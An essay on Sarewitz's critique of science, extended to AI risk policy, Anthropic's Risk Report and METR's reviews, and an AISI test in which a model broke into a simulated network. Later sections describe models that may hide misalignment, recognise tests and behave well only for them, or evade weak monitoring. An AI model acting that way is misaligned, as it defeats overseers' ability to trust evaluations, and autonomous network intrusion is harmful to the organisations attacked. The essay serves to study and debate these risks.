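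Military demand also helped drive the development of jets and transistors. Early jet engines needed an overhaul about every hundred hours, and the military spent decades improving them because it wanted faster aircraft. Boeing then gave its 707 airliner a design similar to that of a tanker it was developing for the Air Force. The Army wanted smaller battlefield radios and helped pay for semiconductor research at Bell Labs, and military orders sustained the young electronics industry in the 1950s. Sarewitz traces 11 of the 13 technologies essential to the iPhone to military investment.

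He thinks this worked partly because the Pentagon could connect universities, manufacturers and users, and could keep buying things that no ordinary customer wanted yet. It also tested scientists' ideas by whether the technology worked. If physicists misunderstand how electrons move through a material, the transistor fails. "Technology keeps science honest," Sarewitz writes. Without such a test, scientists can rely only on one another's opinions, and they drift towards work that their methods make easy to publish.

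Jeff Marqusee, who managed environmental research for the Pentagon, gave Sarewitz an example. One of his scientists was measuring dozens of stress markers in a protected species to give warning when military activity was harming it. Marqusee realised that the work would produce plenty of correlations, but that a base manager could not use them to learn why the animals were declining. He stopped the project, though he admitted it might have produced something useful.

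These are mostly success stories, however. Sarewitz himself names missile defence and the F-35 fighter, which also had missions, as hugely expensive programmes with little civilian benefit. A device can also work when nobody understands it, or when scientists have the explanation wrong. Sarewitz says that for most of history people improved their tools by trial and error with little theory, and that attempts to improve the steam engine led to thermodynamics.

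### Why so many results fail

As evidence of drift, Sarewitz cites studies that other researchers could not repeat. A biotechnology company tried to confirm 53 "landmark" papers and succeeded with six. Psychologists repeated 100 published experiments and got the original result in 39 percent of them. Of 244 Alzheimer's compounds that reached clinical trials between 2002 and 2012, American regulators approved one, which doesn't work very well. The neuroscientist Susan Fitzpatrick told Sarewitz that mice do not develop Alzheimer's on their own, so researchers induce a similar condition in them and then find drugs that treat that condition.

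The numbers are bad, but they do not clearly show that curiosity-driven research is to blame. People who test Alzheimer's compounds on patients are trying to make a drug, and that mission has as hard a test as Sarewitz could want. He also praises the detection of gravitational waves, which confirmed a century-old theory and had no practical goal.

False findings have more to do with statistics than with why the research was done. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which ten are true. If their experiments detect a true effect 80 percent of the time and give a false alarm 5 percent of the time, they will get eight correct positive results and about 50 false ones. If journals print only the positive results, roughly six in seven published findings will be wrong. That proportion is the same whether the researchers were curious or under orders. Small studies make it worse because they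 miss more true effects, and researchers who try several analyses and report the best one raise the rate of false alarms.

Sarewitz acknowledges these pressures. He describes universities that reward grants and publications, and cites a survey in which at least 80 percent of scientists blamed problems such as selective reporting. But he treats them as symptoms of research losing the discipline that military goals once gave it. In *Must Science Be Useful?*, a set of letters about the essay published in The New Atlantis with his reply, the writer Gerald Barnett suggests that scientists may suffer from too much management. Sarewitz partly agrees, and says that the obsession with counting publications harms both free inquiry and the search for solutions to problems. If so, changing what universities reward is a more direct remedy than giving every laboratory a mission.

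A mission can still help if it gives someone a reason to check published research. A company about to spend millions on a drug wants to know whether the paper behind it is right, which is presumably why a biotechnology company tested those 53 papers. But the psychologists who repeated the 100 experiments had no product to build, and they still checked their own field and published the embarrassing results.

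### Weinberg's reactors

It may be impossible to check the answers to some questions. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory and campaigned for nuclear power, proposed the term trans-science for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. His example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. He said that measuring it directly would require building perhaps 1,000 reactors, running them for 10,000 years and counting the accidents.

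If the true rate were one accident per million years of reactor operation, Weinberg's experiment would produce about ten accidents. A country with 100 reactors would wait 10,000 years, on average, for its first. Engineers can estimate how often each pump and valve fails and combine the figures, but they must assume they have thought of every way an accident could happen and know which failures tend to happen together. Geneticists had a similar dispute over multiplying the frequencies of DNA markers, but they could settle much of it by collecting more DNA.

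Weinberg asked scientists to say openly where their knowledge ends, which he thought would take "selfless honesty". Sarewitz thinks they have mostly done the opposite and carried on with research that can never be finished. He extends Weinberg's term "trans-science" to anything too variable to define exactly, such as a tumour, a classroom or the climate. Field trials of genetically modified crops, for example, control the soil and weather, while surveys of real farms include all their variety. The two methods often give different answers about which crops yield more, and no one can tell from the data which is the better guide to the future. This variability is one reason the excess of objectivity persists.

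Sarewitz extends the term "trans-science" too far. Weinberg's question can't be answered because nobody can run the experiment. Sarewitz also applies the term to whether eating less salt improves health. A review of 167 trials and 13 population studies found no clear connection, but a bigger and longer trial could still tell us a good deal. Calling both questions trans-science makes difficult research look impossible. Sarewitz also listed the climate, and scientists have since narrowed their estimate of how strongly it responds to carbon dioxide.

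### The replies

Raj's laboratory liked the idea of trans-science and used it to criticize Sarewitz's argument. It replied that research is itself a complex system, that successes are rare, and that anyone can pick a few and build a story about heroes. Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, makes a similar point in his letter to The New Atlantis. Sarewitz answers that he chose varied cases because no simple formula fits science. Yet he argues in his essay that knowledge advances fastest when people steer it towards solving problems, which is itself a simple formula.

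Other replies list discoveries that nobody steered. Sarewitz had quoted the chemist George Whitesides, who credited curiosity-driven science with only one or two transformative breakthroughs in about a century, quantum mechanics and perhaps genomics. Curry adds antibiotics, nuclear fission, monoclonal antibodies and others. Michael Merrifield, a physicist, noted that he was reading the essay on the World Wide Web, a by-product of particle physics at CERN, over a wireless link that used techniques from radio astronomy. The writer Kenneth Silber described rapamycin, a drug that prevents the rejection of transplanted organs. It came from soil that a medical expedition collected on Easter Island, and it survived because a researcher kept it in his freezer after his company planned to destroy it.

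Sarewitz has good answers to some of these. Alexander Fleming was studying resistance to infection when he discovered penicillin. Scientists at CERN built the web to share information, and radio astronomy began with Bell Labs engineers who wanted to reduce noise on overseas telephone calls. He could have added that rapamycin's discoverer was working on a drug company's search for antimicrobials. But in these histories science leads to technology as well as the reverse, which undermines his own slogan, "technology led; science followed", as much as it undermines Bush's view.

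Sarewitz doesn't answer Curry's example of monoclonal antibodies, which matters most because Herceptin is one. Georges Köhler and César Milstein worked out how to produce these antibodies in 1975, nearly two decades before the Army had a breast cancer programme. Raj's laboratory makes the general point that treatments for cancer and HIV drew on decades of molecular biology that didn't aim to produce them.

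Jeff Tsao and Venkatesh Narayanamurti, who had worked in physical science and engineering, took a middle position. They thought science and technology should work closely together at some stages of a field and separately at others. They quoted the sociologist Robert Merton on geneticists, who study fruit flies because the flies suit the question, not because anyone cares about flies. Brooke Struck, a policy analyst, worried that letting users take over the agenda from scientists would replace one form of capture with another.

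In reply, Sarewitz says that governments should fund pure research and protect it from demands for relevance. He adopts Weinberg's suggestion that they treat it as an overhead, with politicians deciding its share of total technical spending. The essay sounded much less supportive of pure research. His remaining disagreement with his critics is about how large the share should be, and neither side offers evidence on that.

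### Research with AI

*Saving Science* does not discuss AI, but two of Sarewitz's claims in it are easier to examine now that scientists use AI heavily. He warned of a "Datageddon", in which researchers collect data much faster than they can test ideas about it. For instance, more than a hundred factors may influence obesity, and combining a few of them gives billions of possible hypotheses, nearly all of them false.

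AI could widen that gap, because a program can propose hypotheses and search old data for patterns in minutes, while an experiment on mice or a trial in patients still takes months or years.

Sarewitz's greater fear, though, was that untested ideas would enter the literature as findings. A scientist misleads no one by having a long list of hypotheses to check, but may publish them untested if universities keep rewarding publications while testing stays slow and expensive. This problem, again, has more to do with incentives than with curiosity.

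Mathematics is a harder case for the claim that technology keeps science honest. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step and rejects any that does not follow, regardless of the author's reputation. AI systems now write such proofs too.

Lean can check whether the proof holds without any product having to work or fail. Lean is itself a technology, but here it serves as a scientific instrument, and the proof would be just as sound if nobody ever found a use for it. Sarewitz could fairly reply that biologists have no program that can check a claim about metastasis, and that for them a treatment that works in patients is still about the best test.

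## Artificial intelligence and who should judge its risks

Sarewitz took up AI in two short pieces in 2015. One of them, *CRISPR* (Sarewitz, 2015), a comment in *Nature* subtitled "Science can't solve it", responded to warnings about gene editing and AI. Geneticists were worried about CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, and the physicist Stephen Hawking had said that AI could destroy the human race. The US National Academies planned to bring experts together to guide decisions on gene editing. Hundreds of scientists and technologists had signed an open letter calling for research on how to gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

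Sarewitz called the idea that experts should decide such questions "wrong-headed, futile and self-defeating". He repeated his 2004 argument that science does not settle disputes about risk, and pointed to nuclear power, genetically modified crops and cancer screening. He added that nobody knows much about the risks of a new technology, and that experts may care about different things from everyone else. He cited a 2007 study in which the public worried a great deal that nanotechnology would eliminate jobs, while the scientists working on it hardly worried at all. He thought both groups were rational.

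Sarewitz also thought public argument could make a technology safer. Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who coined "trans-science", disliked the exaggeration in public debates about reactors, but he recognised that public pressure had made the United States pay much more attention to reactor safety than the Soviet Union did.

Sarewitz offered World Wide Views, a project coordinated by the Danish Board of Technology, as a model. On a single day, groups of about 100 citizens meet at many sites around the world. They all get the same written and video material, discuss it in moderated groups of five to eight, and vote on policy choices. Thousands of people had taken part since 2009, in sessions on global warming, biodiversity and energy. One group in Washington included a homeless person, a roofer and a physicist. NASA had commissioned similar meetings about how to detect and deal with asteroids,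 and was using the results.

Sarewitz admitted that it was too early to judge the project's effect on policy. The project also leaves experts with more power than his argument suggests, because expert panels vet the material that citizens read. For a session on climate, the panels can draw on decades of assessment reports, but in a 2015 session on AI, someone would have had to decide how much space to give Hawking's views. Nearly all of the comment's evidence comes from other technologies, so Sarewitz assumed that disputes over AI would go the same way.

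*Acknowledging AI's dark side* (Didier, Duan and colleagues, 2015), a letter published in *Science* that September, asked whether AI research should slow down until most people could take part in deciding about it. Sarewitz was one of its 15 signatories, along with philosophers from China and France. The letter goes further than his *Nature* comment, which called for public deliberation to run alongside research and set limits for expert panels. Involving "most people" is also a very demanding condition, since World Wide Views had reached only thousands.

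### Waiting for evidence

A similar argument began in 2025 over evidence-based AI policy, the view that rules for AI should rest on scientific evidence of risk and, in some versions, wait for it. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a California AI safety bill, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, seventeen researchers had argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before committing to strict rules.

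Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence stops governments from getting the evidence they say they want. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study the effects that are easiest to measure, and a good safety record can't rule out a first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years asking for more proof, and Casper and colleagues say the same request is being made in the debate over AI.

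Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation covers how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to put off substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to pass process regulation now, because that would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom each fully met only one of the 15, by having a government AI institute.

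Casper and colleagues do not cite Sarewitz, but they share many of his views. He too thinks researchers' values affect which facts they look for, and he had already described how politicians call for more research as a way to delay. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen researchers had business interests in AI that the article did not disclose. A later note said that several had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Sarewitz's "quiet period" would have required the researchers to declare their business interests.

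Casper and colleagues disagree with Sarewitz about what new evidence would do. They expect it to help governments deliberate and, if the risks are serious, to persuade them to act. Sarewitz's idea of an "excess of objectivity" suggests that both sides would find support in the companies' filings. He may well be right, but the filings would still be worth having, because citizens can't deliberate about incidents they have never heard of. Climate researchers of every opinion could look at the same temperature records, whereas much of what matters about an AI model is known only to the company that built it.

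Rishi Bommasani, who was also first author on the seventeen researchers' article, wants scientists to go beyond collecting evidence and agree on what it means. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), he proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, set up a working group, hold debates and survey its members, using the IPCC's work on climate as a guide. He cites Casper and colleagues but not Sarewitz.

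This looks like exactly what Sarewitz warned against, but Bommasani wants scientists to work on which tests of AI models are trustworthy, and sets aside broader questions such as whether governments should regulate AI now. The European Union's AI Act already requires some developers to test their models with "state of the art" methods, so regulators need someone to tell them which methods qualify. That fits Sarewitz's view that science is most useful once politicians have chosen a direction.

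His other example is harder to treat as a purely scientific question. President Biden's executive order on AI applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Scientists can study how well computing power predicts danger, but someone still has to decide how many harmless models to burden with paperwork to catch a dangerous one. Casper and colleagues think the burden is negligible if the rule only requires registration. A small company might disagree, and better measurements of computing power would not settle that disagreement.

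Bommasani also concedes that a search for consensus can obscure extreme possibilities, because experts agree more easily on expected outcomes. Experts on AI disagree most about the extreme possibilities.

### Values or forecasts

If Sarewitz is right, people who disagree about the risks of AI should also disagree about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) offer a rough test of this in *Why They Disagree*. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026, and used language models to break down what the guests said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their work. Two human reviewers then checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

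The researchers sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one on the same topic and looked for conflicts between them. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the two sides resolved another one. The table gives the share of root disagreements of each type in three debates, except those about definitions, which make up the rest.

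| Type of disagreement | Human extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 33% |

Differences in values explain only a small part of the disagreement about extinction and jobs, less than the proportion of premises that are value judgments would suggest. Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligent AI under control forever, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

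The debate about relationships differs from the other two. Eugenia Kuyda says that AI companions reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the measurements, but doubts that comfort from a machine is the good people should measure. Sarewitz's argument fits this debate well, although the debate is the smallest of the three and the extra weight of values in it is not statistically significant.

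The results for extinction count against his advice to settle values first. LeCun and Yampolskiy could declare their values and still disagree. But the results also give little support to waiting for evidence, because the two sides seldom disagree about current facts. Research may narrow some of the causal disagreements, and people will eventually see who was right about jobs. A forecast about the first superintelligent AI is more like an estimate of the odds of Weinberg's reactor accident, because there is no record of earlier cases to base it on.

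The study supports only limited conclusions. Podcast guests who discuss AI are mostly experts or people close to the field, and Sarewitz argued in the case of nanotechnology that such people have different concerns from the public. Koçak and colleagues also compare the arguments people give without claiming to explain why they give them. A person's values or employer could influence a forecast without appearing as a premise. Sarewitz had suggested something similar about scientific disciplines. Two people who both find extinction unacceptable may also disagree about whether new medicines are worth a one in a thousand chance of it.

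### Low risk, for different reasons

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe due to misalignment in its models from very low to low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or that appears only in some situations.

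In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

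The difference matters because METR's reason, that the models are weak, will stop applying as they improve. If weakness is what keeps them safe, each improvement makes them less safe, whereas risk kept low by good training and safeguards may stay low.

Researchers could settle some of this by planting examples of bad behaviour and counting how many Anthropic's monitoring catches. Anthropic also has evidence that it left out of the published report, and this evidence led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Publishing it would help outsiders more than another experiment would.

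Measuring the models' abilities should also be possible. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also from METR, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

Hidden misalignment is the hardest risk to judge. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just taught them to pass. Someone may invent a better method, so this is not quite trans-science, but running more of the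 same tests will not help much.

How much testing is enough depends on how much risk is acceptable, which even a perfect test can't settle. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 independent tests that closely resemble real use, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 uses. To be equally confident that it misbehaves less than once in a million uses, they would need about three million clean results. When METR calls the report inadequate for "confidently" ruling out misalignment, part of the disagreement may be over how confident a company should have to be before it continues.

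Anthropic also has a lot of influence over how others judge it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk that AI could speed up AI research. The review again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Research can address whether they had crossed it, but Anthropic decides where the threshold is, and had just updated its threshold for automated AI research.

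Outside reviewers can tell the public whether a company's argument is sound, but a sound argument doesn't show that the public would accept the risk. The same distinction applies to peer review in Sarewitz's "myth of accountability".

### A question that a test answered

A result from December 2026 shows that Sarewitz's *Nature* comment goes too far in saying that science "does not limit or resolve controversies about risk". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to find out whether AI models could break into a well-defended network without human help. It had the network's security design reviewed and did not deliberately leave a way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

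OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

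People can accept this result without sharing the institute's values. The question was narrow, success was easy to recognise, and the older model's failures suggest that the network was not too easy. Before the test, people could reasonably disagree about whether a model could do this. That is a much better outcome than one would expect from Sarewitz's account of risk research.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. The crop trials that Sarewitz discussed raise the same difficulty, but here the institute can correct the mistake, add defenders and run the test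 again.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. Few people would dispute that advice, since almost everyone wants secure networks. Whether OpenAI should sell the model, and to whom, is more contentious. The model's hacking skills can also help a company find its own weaknesses, so the answer depends partly on how people weigh the gain to defenders against the harm from misuse. Further tests could help estimate both, but someone still has to decide how much harm to accept for a given gain.

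### Who decides

In practice, companies make many of these decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed training its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of the announcement.

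The decision is a small example of an AI developer slowing down because of the risks, which the 2015 letter discussed. But the letter called for slowing research so that more people could take part in deciding, while Anthropic used its delay for technical work. The company chose when to stop, what to fix and when it expected to start again. Few people are likely to object to a company being careful with its own product. Anthropic will also make the decision to resume in January, which affects everyone else much more.

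Amodei does not think companies should decide everything, and he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put independent evaluators inside companies, and limit the speed of AI development. Legislation would give elected politicians a say, and he argues that publishing detailed analyses of risk improves public oversight. But he has already ruled out stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. The last is a technical judgement, but the first two depend heavily on what people value and which dangers they fear most.

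In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomes the delay but thinks it is far too short. The group estimates the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and wants an immediate pause while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

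Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how long it will take to make AI safe, which citizens cannot estimate. Citizens at a World Wide Views meeting could not have told Anthropic whether six weeks was enough to secure its model weights, but they could have said how much risk they would accept for earlier medical advances, or whether they would rather slow down even if China might catch up. Sarewitz wanted such answers to set the limits within which experts work. Amodei's proposed laws could help do that if legislators chose the limits themselves, but much less if legislators left companies and evaluators to define "acceptable risk".
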